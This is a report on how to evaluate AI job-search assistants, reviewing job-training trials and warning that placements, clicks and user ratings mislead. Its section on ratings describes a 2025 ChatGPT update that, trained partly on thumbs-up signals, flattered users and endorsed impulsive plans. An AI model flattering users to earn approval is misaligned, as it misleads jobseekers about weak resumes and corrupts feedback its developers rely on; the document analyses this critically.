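Chatbot developers can most easily measure how users feel at the end of a conversation. JOBS II collected similar measures within a week of the workshop. Participants rated its relevance to their needs at 4.5 out of 5 on average, and their trainers and fellow participants at more than 6.7 out of 7. Their confidence in job search had risen from 3.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

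Ratings that high leave little room for variation, so they could hardly have been used to identify the high-risk people, who were the only ones with a measurable benefit six months later. Finnish participants were almost as enthusiastic but were no more likely overall than the control group to find work. In MyGoals, many participants reported good relationships with their coaches, whatever happened to their pay. A digital coach offered to French jobseekers had no detectable effect on their wellbeing. User ratings, even sincere ones, are a poor proxy for lasting benefit.

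For a chatbot, the gap could be wider, because its developers can train it on those ratings. After a user's fourth rejection, the most comforting reply may be that the employer made a mistake and the right job will come along. The JOBS workshops taught people to expect rejection, plan for it, and go to the next employer with a better answer to the question that went badly. That conversation is less soothing and might get a lower rating.

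A comforting assistant could also replace people who would help more. JOBS participants practiced asking friends and former colleagues for leads, which is awkward, and many jobseekers would rather talk to software that never seems disappointed in them. A jobseeker who talks to a chatbot every evening and stops calling former colleagues may feel calmer after each conversation while becoming less likely to hear about a job. The chatbot's developers would see more use and better ratings, and would notice the problem only if they asked users months later how they were doing and who else they had talked to.

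## When targets and ratings mislead: the Job Training Partnership Act

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), passed in 1982, created what was the main federal training program for disadvantaged workers until 2000. It tied part of each training center's budget to how many participants had jobs soon after leaving and how much those jobs paid. Researchers ran a large randomized trial of the program, which later let economists compare these targets with its effects. They also asked participants in the trial whether the program had helped them. Hires and user ratings are the two scores that developers of a job-transition assistant can collect most easily, and JTPA is one of the few programs where researchers have compared both with impact.

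### How the targets worked

More than 600 local centers ran the program, offering classroom training for an occupation, subsidized jobs with private employers and help with job search. The program had money for less than 3 percent of the people who qualified, so centers had a lot of freedom to choose whom to serve (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, *The Performance of Performance Standards*, 2011).

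*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith 2002) describes how centers were rewarded for their results. Each year the federal government set standards for the share of participants with jobs and for their average pay. Centers measured both on the day a participant left the program or 13 weeks later. States could adjust the standards and decided how large the rewards were. A successful center could add as much as 20 to 30 percent to its regular budget, while one that fell far short could face a sanction. Centers could not use the reward money for staff bonuses, but they valued it because it came with fewer restrictions than their regular funds.

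Early outcomes were quick and cheap to collect, since it takes only a phone call to find out whether someone has a job. But a target based on them works only if the people with the best outcomes also gained the most from the program.

Here are two invented participants. Carl is a machinist who lost his job last month. Denise has not worked for four years.

| | Carl | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| On leaving the program | Job at $8 an hour | No job |
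| 13 weeks later | Earning $320 a week | Earning $150 a week |
| Earnings over 30 months | $36,000 | $14,000 |
| Earnings without the program | $35,500 | $8,000 |
| Impact | $500 | $6,000 |

Carl improves the center's score on every measure, although Denise gained twelve times as much. The pay measures included only people with jobs, so Denise's new job lowers the center's average pay at 13 weeks. If she had stayed jobless, she would have lowered only the employment rate.

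A center that responds by admitting more people like Carl is cream skimming, which means choosing participants who would do well anyway. This wouldn't be wasteful if people with good prospects also gained the most from training, because the targets would then lead centers to the right applicants. Data are needed to tell whether they do.

### Testing the targets against the trial

Sixteen centers took part in the trial between late 1987 and 1989. Researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could use the program or to a control group that could not for 18 months. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) used the results for adults to test the targets.

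To see whether impact rose with the scores, they sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics recorded before random assignment, such as race, age, schooling, time since the last job, receipt of welfare and training center. For each subgroup they estimated the program's impact by comparing people in the two arms of the trial, and scaled it up because about 40 percent of those offered a place never enrolled. They also calculated the subgroup's average score on each target. Then they fitted a line through the subgroups:

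$$\text{impact}_g = a + b \times \text{score}_g$$

If a target were a good guide to impact, $b$ would be clearly positive. The table gives estimates of $b$ for earnings over the 18 and 30 months after random assignment, rescaled to score differences that a center might plausibly see.

| Difference in a subgroup's score | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
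| $1 more per hour on leaving | −$578 | −$1,730 | +$465 | −$1,406 |
| $10 more per week at 13 weeks | −$37 | −$121 | +$67 | −$208 |
| 10 points more in work on leaving | −$12 | −$207 | +$254 | +$367 |
| 10 points more in work at 13 weeks | +$151 | −$187 | +$258 | +$1,872 |

For example, women in a subgroup whose hourly pay on leaving the program was $1 higher gained $578 less from it over 18 months than women in the comparison subgroup. Nine of the 16 estimates are negative, so higher scores often went with smaller gains. The employment measures did somewhat better for men, but even there the evidence is weak. None of the 16 estimates is significant at the 5 percent level, and no score explains more than about 8 percent of the variation in earnings impacts.

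Waiting 13 weeks to measure outcomes usually didn't help. The lock-in effect doesn't explain the poor results either. If it did, the scores should have predicted impacts over 30 months better than impacts over 18 months, but they did worse in six of the eight comparisons.

The subgroup impacts in this test are imprecise, and the 30-month sample was less than a quarter the size of the 18-month one. With impacts this noisy, even a good target would seem to explain little of the variation in them. So the trial shows that the targets were an unreliable guide for centers, but it doesn't prove that they steered centers in the wrong direction. The 16 centers were also volunteers rather than a random sample, because too many others refused to take part.

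Evidence from other programs makes the result more credible. Heckman and colleagues found six earlier studies that compared short-term scores with impact, and four reached much the same conclusion. One covered Job Corps, a training program for young people. It grouped centers by how they ranked on their own performance measures over three years and found no systematic difference in impact, as measured by a randomized trial, between high- and low-ranking centers.

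The study most favorable to short-term measures looked at a program that trained welfare recipients as home health aides. Every short-term measure rose with the gain in earnings. But the program taught one occupation to people in similar circumstances, which probably made their outcomes easier to compare. An assistant that advises everyone from cashiers to engineers, on everything from resumes to retraining, is much more like JTPA.

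These results concern outcome levels, such as the share of participants who are employed. They don't rule out using early differences between randomly assigned groups to predict later differences, as the surrogate index did for Riverside.

### What cream skimming cost

Heckman and colleagues also estimated impact by assuming that the program did not change people's order in the earnings ranking. Under this assumption, the middle earner among people offered a place would have ranked in the middle of the control group too, so the difference between the two groups' middle earners is the program's impact on that person. Making the same comparison at every rank shows whether high earners gained more than low earners.

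For women, the estimated gain was zero up to the 20th percentile, because women at those percentiles earned nothing over the 18 months in either group. From there to the 90th percentile the gain was about $800, and it was larger at the very top. For men, the gain was roughly level from the 10th percentile to the median, then fell and rose again, with wide margins of error. A center that chose women with good prospects over women with middling ones would therefore have produced about the same gain per person.

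The ranking assumption is strong. If training lifted Denise past people who would otherwise have earned more than her, the method would credit some of her gain to the wrong person. Still, the subgroup comparisons, which don't need this assumption, also show no consistent pattern. Women on welfare gained an estimated $3,624 over 30 months, while other women lost $947, which suggests cream skimming would waste money. Men who had a job when they applied gained $2,839 over 18 months, compared with $719 for unemployed men, which suggests the opposite. Most of the other differences were too uncertain to interpret.

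Heckman and colleagues conclude that cream skimming did little to raise or lower the program's total benefit, so the case against it rests mostly on fairness. Under the law, centers were supposed to serve people who could benefit from training and were most in need of it. A center that turned away people like Denise was failing to serve those most in need, even if its average impact didn't fall.

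The extent of cream skimming is also unclear. One study of Tennessee, which Heckman and colleagues review, estimated that the job placement rate would have been 61.6 percent instead of 70.7 percent if eligible people had taken part at random. But centers were not responsible for the whole gap, since many people with little schooling had never heard of the program. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favored applicants with low expected earnings despite the targets, apparently because they wanted to help those worst off. Software that ranks users by their chance of being hired would not do this unless its developers designed it to.

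### How centers responded to the targets

Staff could raise scores by changing the services they offered, as well as by choosing participants. Heckman and colleagues use invented numbers to show how this can do damage that their own test would miss. Suppose job search help produces an impact of 40 and a score of 40 for everyone. Classroom training produces an impact of 100 but a score of only 20 for one group, and an impact of 30 and a score of 10 for another. Staff who cared only about impact would train the first group and give job search help to the second. Staff who cared only about the score would give everyone job search help, which lowers the first group's impact by 60. Both groups would then have the same impact and the same score, so the loss would not show up in the data.

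Something like this seems to have happened in Illinois. Carolyn Heinrich studied a training center in Cook County and found that as budgets shrank, staff kept up the number of clients by moving them to cheaper services that gave less value for money. The center passed its targets on to its contractors, which it chose mainly by how cheaply they had placed people in the past. It also set them higher targets than its own, in case some of them failed.

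Centers could also raise their scores without changing anything for participants, because they had some control over when a person officially left the program. If a man finished a course in May and found a job in July, the center could count him as a success instead of a failure by waiting until July to close his file. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Performance Incentives*, found that centers did time exits to increase their awards, and that doing so reduced the benefit of the training. In their chapter in the 2011 book, they distinguish bookkeeping tricks that do no other harm from gaming that raises the score and makes the service worse. They also describe a less obvious problem, in which staff do something useful but neglect something more useful that would score lower.

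The law that replaced JTPA kept the same basic approach. In 2002, government auditors reported that the need to meet targets might be the main factor in deciding who got services under the new program.

Targets may still have helped by making staff work harder. If that had raised everyone's earnings by $100, it would have increased $a$ in the equation and left $b$ unchanged. Heckman and colleagues could find only one study of such an effect in a jobs program, a British study that found gains in small teams but not in large ones.

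### What participants thought

If targets are unreliable, another option is to ask the people who used the service. About 18 months after they applied, JTPA participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether the training or other help had got them a job or improved their performance in one. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006), in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, compared these answers with the trial's results.

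| Group | Said the program helped | Effect on earnings over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 |
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 |

Only the gain for adult women is clearly different from zero. Young people were the most satisfied, although the program probably did nothing for young women and may have lowered young men's earnings. Four groups are too few to show whether ratings track impacts, so Smith and colleagues repeated the comparison for smaller subgroups, and again by matching people according to their rank in earnings. They found no consistent relationship between ratings and impacts, except that among adult women both rose with earnings. In all four groups, more than half of the people who had earned nothing since applying said the program had helped.

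The ratings were correlated with other factors. Adults who reported classroom training were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to say yes than those who reported no training. For job search help, the cheapest service, the difference was 8.5 points for men and 2 for women. Adults with no earnings were 17 or 18 points less likely to say yes than those in the top quarter of earners. People whose pay had risen since before the program were also more positive, though many were recovering from a temporary drop in pay.

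Smith and colleagues suggest that participants reason like amateur scientists. Working out what would have happened without the program is hard, so people judge by what they can see, such as how much help they got and how they are doing now. This would explain why ratings and targets were more closely related to each other than to impact. Adults who had a job when they left the program were about 12 points more likely to say that it had helped. Users' ratings and placements would both rise if the local job market improved, so a developer who saw them rise together might mistake this for confirmation that the assistant was working.

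Another explanation, which the data can't rule out, is that participants valued something the trial didn't measure, such as a better schedule or prospects beyond 18 months. But the question asked about getting a job or doing better in one, and in a psychology experiment reviewed in the same paper, people misjudged a benefit even when researchers could measure it directly. Conway and Ross randomly assigned students to a study skills class or its waiting list. The class did not raise grades, but students who took it reported more improvement than those on the waiting list, because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. This is another reason to take the first measurement before an assistant gives any advice.

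### The same question in two other programs

Smith and colleagues then repeated the analysis for two more randomized trials. Smith, Whalley and Wilcox report the results in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021) and give the wording of the questions in slides from 2012.

The National Supported Work Demonstration gave intensive, expensive help to people with severe difficulty finding work, including long-term welfare recipients and people with criminal records. Participants reported whether the program had prepared them for a regular job. As in JTPA, their answers were strongly related to how they were doing but not consistently related to the program's impact.

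The third program, Jobs First, was a Connecticut welfare reform that limited how long people could draw benefits and let them keep more of their earnings. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the time limit had led them to go to work sooner. This time, agreement rose modestly with the estimated impact, especially among older participants.

Smith and colleagues think the wording may explain the difference. The Connecticut question named one outcome, which was largely up to the participant, and asked for a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. But the program and its participants were different too, and one success in three tests is weak evidence. Smith and colleagues propose asking people more directly for the percent chance that they would be working today if they had not taken part. If 60 percent of an assistant's users had jobs and the average answer among all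 users was 55 percent, the users would be crediting it with a gain of 5 percentage points. This figure would estimate the assistant's effect on employment, but it would need to be checked against a trial before anyone relied on it.

### Placements, clicks and thumbs-up

A developer who rewards an assistant for placements is using JTPA's main target. The assistant could raise its score by suggesting quick job search to someone who would gain more from a course, or by sending most of its reminders to users with strong resumes. Software that learns from past hires could do this without anyone intending it, as with Detroit's temporary-help jobs. Like the JTPA centers, developers may also be tempted to choose when they count results. If they drop inactive accounts, or count only users who report back, the placement rate rises even if no one else gets a job. They can avoid this by counting everyone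 who started, on a date fixed in advance.

Clicks happen even earlier, before the user has applied for anything. They measure what attracts people, which may differ from what would benefit them.

Users who give a thumbs-up usually do so within seconds of the reply. JTPA participants couldn't tell whether the program had raised their earnings even after about a year and a half, so a user is even less able to judge a cover letter that no employer has read. If users also judge by how much help they seem to get, they may prefer a long, polished answer to a short one that tells them to phone a former colleague. The JTPA participants were poorer and had less schooling than many displaced workers, who may be better judges of a job search, so their ratings should be tested before anyone relies on them.

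Training a model on such ratings can make the problem worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulsive plans. The company started withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this signal, along with other changes, had weakened the one that had been limiting flattery. Users who tried the new version before the launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

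The update was for a general chatbot, and OpenAI did not measure its effect on job searches. But a jobseeker who hears that a weak resume is excellent will probably rate the reply highly and send the resume out unchanged.

Ratings are still useful for things users can judge on the spot, such as whether a reply was confusing, rude or wrong about where they used to work. Developers can fix those faults without claiming that a higher rating means more people in better jobs.

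## Online advice in France: a general digital coach and a message fitted to the jobseeker

Placements and user ratings are poor guides to whether advice helped, so the best evidence on automated advice comes from trials that track jobseekers' employment. The French public employment agency has taken part in two large trials of this kind. The first tested a website that gave a broad mix of tips to all kinds of jobseekers. In the second, researchers predicted what was holding each person back and tried to address it with a message of a few sentences.

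### What Bob Emploi did

Bayes Impact, a nonprofit based in Paris and San Francisco, launched the website Bob Emploi in November 2016, when unemployment in France was about 10 percent. The nonprofit's chief executive said the site could lower unemployment by up to a tenth. France's employment agency, Pôle emploi (now France Travail), gave the developers data that few private sites have, including ten years of unemployment records for a sample of jobseekers, the vacancies on its job board and a yearly survey of employers' hiring plans.

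New users entered their age, education, town, target occupation and desired pay. The site scored their chances of finding work, based on demand for the occupation, competition for its jobs and how well they met the requirements. It then ranked steps they could take. Someone aiming for an occupation with few openings might see related occupations, or nearby towns with more vacancies. Users also reported how many applications they had sent and how many interviews and offers had followed. Someone with forty applications and one interview might get advice about their resume. The site did not list jobs, but it gave general tips, such as how to behave in an interview, as well as step-by-step plans and regular emails with reminders and encouragement.

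The developers relied less on data for this advice than they had planned. They had hoped to learn from the agency's records what makes a job search succeed, but the records did not show what kind of job people had found or how they had looked for it. The predictions were too weak to use, so the developers based the advice on interviews with recruiters, caseworkers and career coaches.

### What the trial found

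Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2022), in *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, tested the site with 212,277 people who had been unemployed for a year or less. The site was public, so the researchers could not keep anyone off it. Instead, they encouraged a randomly chosen 56.3 percent to use it, with three emails and an invitation to a 90-minute session at their local office, where caseworkers presented the site. The researchers followed everyone in the agency's records for 18 months, and 22 percent also answered an online survey.

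Of those encouraged, 27.2 percent attended a session or opened an account, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. Only 13.2 percent opened an account. Older people were more likely to take up the offer. Of those who did, 46 percent were 40 or older, compared with 27 percent of those who did not.

Encouragement changed how people searched only slightly. It raised the share who used personal contacts by 1.7 percentage points, from 62.3 percent, and the share who followed up with employers after applying by 1 point, from 42.1 percent. It also raised the share who met their caseworker within six months by 2.4 points, though some of those meetings may have been the sessions themselves. Both groups searched for about seven and a half hours a week. Encouraged people did not send more applications, and did not look at a wider range of occupations or places, although the site often recommended it.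 They felt slightly more supported but slightly less motivated, and their overall wellbeing was the same.

The score for job prospects did not make people more realistic about how soon they would find a job. Among people whose expectations the researchers could check, 69 percent of the control group had been too optimistic, and the share was about the same for those encouraged to use the site.

None of this led to more work:

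| Outcome over 18 months | Not encouraged | Effect of encouragement | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a job at some point | 59.1% | +0.02 points | −0.40 to +0.44 points |
| Had a job with a contract of over six months | 25.6% | +0.09 points | −0.27 to +0.46 points |
| Days unemployed | 418.9 | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.3 |
| Benefits received | €6,070 | +€13 | −€67 to +€92 |

### What the intervals rule out

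The intervals are narrow because the sample is large, but they describe the effect of an offer that almost three-quarters of people did not take up. Dividing by the 27-point difference in take-up gives the effect on those who accepted the offer. The interval for having had a job then runs from about −1.5 to +1.6 points. If the sessions did nothing and only people with an account could benefit, the upper end would be about 3.4 points.

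The trial therefore rules out an effect as large as the chief executive had promised. Cutting users' time out of work by a tenth would have meant about 42 fewer days unemployed, but the confidence interval for people who accepted the offer excludes any reduction of more than about a week. It doesn't exclude a one-percentage-point increase in their chance of finding a job, which would be worthwhile for a cheap website.

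Ben Dhia and colleagues checked whether the average effect of zero hid gains for some groups. They looked for differences by age and education, then used machine learning to search across many more characteristics in the agency's records, and found no group that benefited. However, the records did not include what people believed about their chances or how many hours they searched, and both mattered in the second French trial.

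Ben Dhia and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments had better results because researchers helped design the tools, whereas Bob Emploi was closer to what jobseekers normally find online. In a later version of the paper, *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026) suggest that coaching may need to come with recommendations of specific jobs. Their trial didn't test either explanation.

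The small changes in behavior may explain why the trial detected no effect on employment. Suppose that using personal contacts raises someone's chance of finding a job by 10 percentage points, which would be a large effect. If an additional 1.7 percent of people use them, employment rises by only 0.17 points, well within the trial's margin of error. A trial like this therefore can't easily distinguish correct advice that few people follow from wrong advice.

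### Sorting jobseekers by what they expect

*Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) starts from the idea that people struggle to find work for different reasons. Some look at too few occupations. Others search too little or aim too low, and a list of new occupations helps with neither problem.

In October 2023, France Travail invited 375,000 jobseekers to an online survey, and 52,465 entered the trial. One question asked for their chances of finding a job within three months. The researchers wanted to know how far each answer was from the truth:

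$$\text{forecast error} = \text{stated chance of finding a job} - \text{actual chance}$$

The share of similar people who find jobs is a reasonable estimate of one person's chance, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers had surveys from 2021 to 2023 in which people answered the same question, and records of whether they then found work. They trained an algorithm on these data to predict the error in a person's answer from the answer itself and the person's age, education, work history, location and target occupation. If Ruth, the claims processor, gave herself a 15 percent chance and 25 percent of people like her found work in time, her predicted error would be −10 percentage points.

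The researchers labeled people whose predicted error fell below a cutoff pessimists and everyone else optimists. They chose the cutoff that made the average errors of the two groups as different as possible. About a third of participants were pessimists. These are the figures for people who received no advice:

| | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of a job within three months | 15.8% | 59.0% |
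| Found a job within three months | 18.8% | 31.0% |
| Hours of searching per week | 11.4 | 13.8 |
| Lowest monthly pay they would accept | €2,055 | €2,091 |
| Applications | 1.39 | 1.22 |

The labels can mislead, because pessimists underestimated their chances by only 3 points on average, while optimists overestimated theirs by 28. Pessimists were mostly right to expect a harder search. They stood out for expecting less benefit from searching more. They thought an extra hour a week would raise their chance of an offer by 0.57 points, compared with 0.88 points among optimists.

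### Two messages

Participants who agreed to receive personal advice saw it at the end of the survey. One message named four occupations close to the one they wanted and said that applying more widely could improve their chances. Two were occupations that people with the same target had listed as interests, and two were ones they often applied to.

The other message went only to pessimists because it might have raised optimists' expectations, which were already too high. It said that searching works and that half of jobseekers spend at least ten hours a week on it. It also encouraged people to apply for better-paid jobs. If the lowest pay someone would accept was below the median for jobseekers with the same target occupation in the same region, the message suggested aiming for that median. The researchers left the figure out for people already above it because it might have discouraged them.

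The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of each group to get no advice. They split the remaining pessimists evenly between the two messages and offered the remaining optimists the suggested occupations. About two-thirds of people agreed to see the advice, and the results below are intention-to-treat effects.

### What the messages changed

For pessimists, the results were as follows:

| Outcome | No advice | Effect of suggested occupations | Effect of motivational message |
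|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of searching per week, a month later | 12.1 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Lowest monthly pay they would accept | €2,034 | +0.6% | +1.9% |
| Found a job within 12 months | 40.7% | +1.8 points | +2.2 points |
| Had a permanent contract, among those who found a job | 19.9% | −2.1 points | −1.1 points |

The motivational message increased job search mainly among people who had been searching for less than ten hours a week. They added 1.6 hours a week, while people already searching more than that added almost nothing. The chance of finding a job within a year rose by 2.9 percentage points for the first group and an estimated 0.7 points for the second, but this difference could be due to chance.

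People whose minimum pay had been below the median for their occupation raised it by 2.4 percent. They were 11.5 percentage points more likely to apply to at least one vacancy paying more than their old minimum. Those who found work were about 5 points more likely to earn more than that minimum, although this estimate is only weakly significant and leaves out people who found no job. The number of applications did not change.

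The figures on search hours and minimum pay come from a follow-up survey that about a quarter of participants completed. Jobseekers who have just read that half of their peers search for ten hours a week may also overstate their own hours. The employment results are more reliable because they come from employers' records and cover almost all participants, but the interval for the 2.9-point gain is wide, from about 0.4 to 5.4 points.

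Crépon and colleagues estimate that the message put roughly 200 more people in work. They apply the 2.9 points to all of the approximately 6,800 pessimists assigned the message, although many were already searching for more than ten hours. Using the average of 2.2 points gives about 150, which is still a good result for a short automated message.

Suggesting occupations to optimists increased their applications to vacancies by 11 percent, and their applications in the suggested occupations by 21 percent. They were no more likely to find a job within 12 months, and their contracts and pay were about the same. The extra applications came from people who already thought they had a fair chance outside their main occupation. Their beliefs barely changed, so the list seems to have reminded them of options they already knew about.

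Pessimists did not apply to more vacancies in the suggested occupations or in any other. But among those who used the agency's platform, the number of unsolicited applications to firms nearly doubled, from 0.26 to 0.50 per person. They were also slightly more likely to find a job, and the jobs were more often fixed-term, though both employment effects are weakly significant. Crépon and colleagues tentatively suggest that the list may simply have prompted people to contact employers.

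This result weakens the case for matching advice to the person. The two messages raised pessimists' employment by similar amounts, so the trial doesn't show that the fitted message gets more people hired than the standard one. Its advantage is in the kind of job people get, and the evidence for that is weaker. The trial also can't show whether the motivational message would have helped optimists who search little, because none of them got it.

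The two French trials are more compatible than they look. About 63 percent of pessimists saw the advice, so an average gain of 2.2 points among all pessimists offered it implies a gain of about 3.5 points among those who saw it. If pessimists make up a third of jobseekers and nobody else benefits, the average gain among all jobseekers who saw the advice would be a little over 1 point. The Bob Emploi trial could not have ruled out a gain of that size.

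### Telling people what similar workers earn

The motivational message urged people to expect more. In theory, this could lead them to turn down more offers and stay unemployed longer. Crépon and colleagues cite a German trial in which information about wages had this effect. But the paper they cite, *Wage Expectations and Job Search* (Altmann, Mahlstedt and colleagues, 2026), studied jobseekers in Denmark and found that the information helped people find work faster.

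The 9,247 participants first guessed what similar people had earned when they returned to work. The researchers defined similar people by age, sex, education, time unemployed, previous hours, previous pay and industry. They then showed a random half of participants the true average from official records. A quarter had guessed at least 15 percent too high, and a fifth at least 15 percent too low. Many had relied too heavily on their old pay. When similar workers' pay had changed by 10 percent, participants on average expected a change of only 5 percent.

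People who had guessed far too high lowered the minimum they would accept by 1.6 percent and looked at 26 percent more job ads in the following week. Over the next six months, their employment rate was 3.9 percentage points higher, though they earned slightly less per hour. People who had guessed far too low raised their minimum by 3.9 percent, and their employment rate was about 4 points higher over the next three months. Those who had guessed about right changed little.

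Surprisingly, people who had become choosier returned to work faster. Altmann and colleagues found that these jobseekers were less willing to move or commute a long way, and that all their additional jobs were in their own municipality. In Denmark, applications close to home are more than twice as likely to lead to a job as those outside the jobseeker's region. Higher expected pay may have led people to stop applying for distant jobs they were unlikely to get.

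An assistant could give both figures, but the Danish one is better because it shows what similar people earned. The French figure shows what other jobseekers said they would accept, so an assistant that used it could pass on their mistakes. If claims processors who lose their jobs usually start their next job at $23 an hour, Ruth should know this before she turns down the billing office's $25.

"Optimist" also had different definitions in the two trials. In France it meant someone who overestimated their chance of finding a job, and in Denmark someone who overestimated their pay. The same person can overestimate one and underestimate the other, so a single label for someone's outlook isn't enough to choose advice.

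### Volunteers who had changed occupation

In the Netherlands, de Koning, Muller and colleagues (2026, *Online Buddies for Job Seekers*) used a website to connect jobseekers with people instead of advising them automatically. It paired people looking for work in occupations with poor prospects with volunteers, called buddies, who had recently found jobs in a new occupation. Jobseekers could pick from up to seven profiles, then chat online or arrange a call. They could also watch a video of nine people describing how they had switched occupations.

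The analysis covers 524 unemployed people, about half of them randomly chosen for access. Of those chosen, 53 percent opened an account and 19 percent found a buddy. In the first year, the effects were small and could have been due to chance. In months 13 to 18, 52 percent of the control group were employed. The rate was 6 points higher among people with access, who also earned €226 more a month. Among people who had been unemployed for more than 17 weeks, employment rose by about 9 points within two months. People with shorter spells gained almost nothing. The researchers had predicted that those unemployed for longer would be more open to alternatives.

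These are large effects from very little contact. If only people who found a buddy had benefited, the 6-point effect would mean an average gain of about 32 points for them. The video or the invitation may have helped the others, but chance may have inflated the estimate because the sample was small. Only 6 or 7 percent of the jobseekers contacted had expressed interest, so the results apply to people who wanted this kind of help.

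Jobseekers with access did not send more applications or report more motivation. But the control group considered fewer occupations over time, while the group with access considered about as many as before. Among the 55 people who found work and answered a survey, 86 percent of those with access had changed occupation, compared with 65 percent of the others. The evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that talking with someone who has moved into an occupation can help a jobseeker keep considering it. An assistant could suggest such a conversation and help the user find the person and prepare questions.

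### What to find out before advising

These trials suggest asking several questions before recommending anything:

- How many hours a week does the person search? The motivational message did most for people below ten hours.
- What is the lowest pay they would accept, and what do similar workers earn after a layoff? In Denmark, correcting large errors in either direction helped.
- Which other occupations would they consider, and how do they rate their chances there? In France, suggestions increased applications only among people who already saw some chance.
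- How many applications have led to interviews, and how many interviews to offers? Bob Emploi already asked this, and it shows whether the resume or the interview needs work.
- How long have they been out of work? The Dutch site helped people who had been searching for months. In Germany, *Learning about Job Search* (2015) reports that a brochure with search advice and encouragement mainly helped people at risk of long unemployment.

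The best kind of advice may also depend on how well a jobseeker's last job suited them. In a trial with more than 1,250 jobseekers, Pellizzari and coauthors compared job suggestions based on people's experience with ones based on a test of their skills. Both helped on average. The skills-based suggestions worked especially well for people with little experience whose last job had suited them badly. The experience-based suggestions may have slowed down people with little experience whose last job had suited them well.

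An assistant can ask most of these questions in a few minutes. Predicting a forecast error is harder because it requires records of what happened to thousands of earlier jobseekers, which most developers don't have. The prediction may not be necessary, since the French message had its clearest effects on people who searched little or asked for low pay, and jobseekers can report both themselves.

An assistant should ask why someone searches little before using other people's effort to push them. Ruth might search for six hours a week because she looks after her father, and telling her that others search for ten would not give her more time. In Crépon and colleagues' model, the message works partly because people feel uncomfortable doing less than others. They measured the message's effects on search and work, so the trial can't show whether that discomfort did any harm.

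### Why more applications is a weak proxy

In these trials, the number of applications jobseekers sent was a poor guide to who found work, though it is easy to count and an assistant that writes cover letters can raise it. French pessimists sent more applications than optimists and found fewer jobs, although they also had worse prospects. The motivational message and the Dutch website both raised employment without raising the number of applications. Among optimists, the suggested occupations raised the number of applications without raising employment.

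The optimists' extra applications may still have helped some of them find work. The 11 percent increase is less than half an application per person, and it comes from participants who had recently applied through the agency's platform, fewer than a fifth of the total. If each application had a 3 percent chance of leading to a job, the increase would raise employment by about 1.4 points among those users and by roughly a quarter of a point among all optimists. The trial could not have detected a gain that small. A developer who reported an 11 percent rise in applications would still make a modest gain sound large.

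The number of applications also doesn't show which jobs people apply for. The motivational message led low-paid jobseekers to better-paid vacancies, and the Danish information led some people to jobs closer to home. In both cases, the number of applications stayed about the same while the mix of jobs improved.

Application counts are even less informative when people have to reach a target. Danish jobseekers usually have to record at least two applications a week, and many record exactly two, probably leaving out others they sent. *The Impact of Job Search Requirements and the Salience of Monitoring* (Breda, 2026) describes a France Travail trial of such targets, in which some caseworkers will be encouraged to set a minimum number of applications for each jobseeker. The researchers will track employment as well as search behavior, so they should be able to see whether people who have to apply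 more also find more work.

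## What a job recommender should rank by: two experiments at the French employment service

An assistant that suggests vacancies has to pick a few out of thousands. Developers usually rank them by how likely the person is to click, apply or get the job, because they have records of those events. But the jobs a person would like most are often hard to get, and the easiest ones to get may not be worth having. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) works out which ranking would leave jobseekers best off and compares it with simpler ones in two experiments at France Travail.

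### The value of showing someone a vacancy

In their model, a jobseeker comes across vacancies one at a time and decides whether to apply for each. Every vacancy has a utility, $U$, which measures how good the job would be for that person, and a probability, $p$, that an application would succeed. Applying takes time and effort, $k$, and a rejection causes discouragement, $R$. Skipping the vacancy is worth $rV_0$ to them, where $V_0$ is the total value of continuing to search and $r$ is the rate at which people discount the future. Multiplying by $r$ puts $V_0$ on the same scale as $U$.

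The lowest utility that makes a vacancy worth applying for is

$$U^* = rV_0 - R + \frac{k + R}{p}$$

with $k$ and $R$ converted to the same scale. The formula adds the cost of getting such a job to the value of searching. If one application in five succeeds, a person needs five on average, which means paying $k$ five times and $R$ four times. In general the cost is $k/p + R(1/p - 1)$, so a job that is harder to get has to be better to justify an application.

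The surplus, $\Delta = U - U^*$, is the amount by which a vacancy exceeds this minimum. People also have reasons to apply or not that a recommender can't observe, such as a friend who works at the company. In the model, these reasons add a random amount to the surplus, and a person applies if the total is above zero. The model assumes that the random amount follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with a spread of $\sigma$, so the chance of applying is $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$.

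The value of showing someone the vacancy is the chance of success multiplied by the average surplus, counting zero whenever the person would not apply:

$$\text{value} = p\,\sigma \log\left(1 + e^{\Delta/\sigma}\right)$$

Bied and colleagues prove that sorting vacancies by this value is best for the jobseeker, provided that people don't become choosier when their recommendations improve. If they do, the benefit is smaller but still positive.

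### Four vacancies, four winners

Suppose that $\sigma = 1$, $rV_0 - R = 10$ and $k + R = 0.5$, and that an assistant can show a jobseeker only one of these invented vacancies:

| Vacancy | Utility | Chance of success if they apply | Lowest utility worth applying for | Surplus | Chance of applying | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 5% | 20 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| B | 13.2 | 20% | 12.5 | 0.7 | 67% | 0.22 |
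| C | 11.6 | 50% | 11 | 0.6 | 65% | 0.52 |
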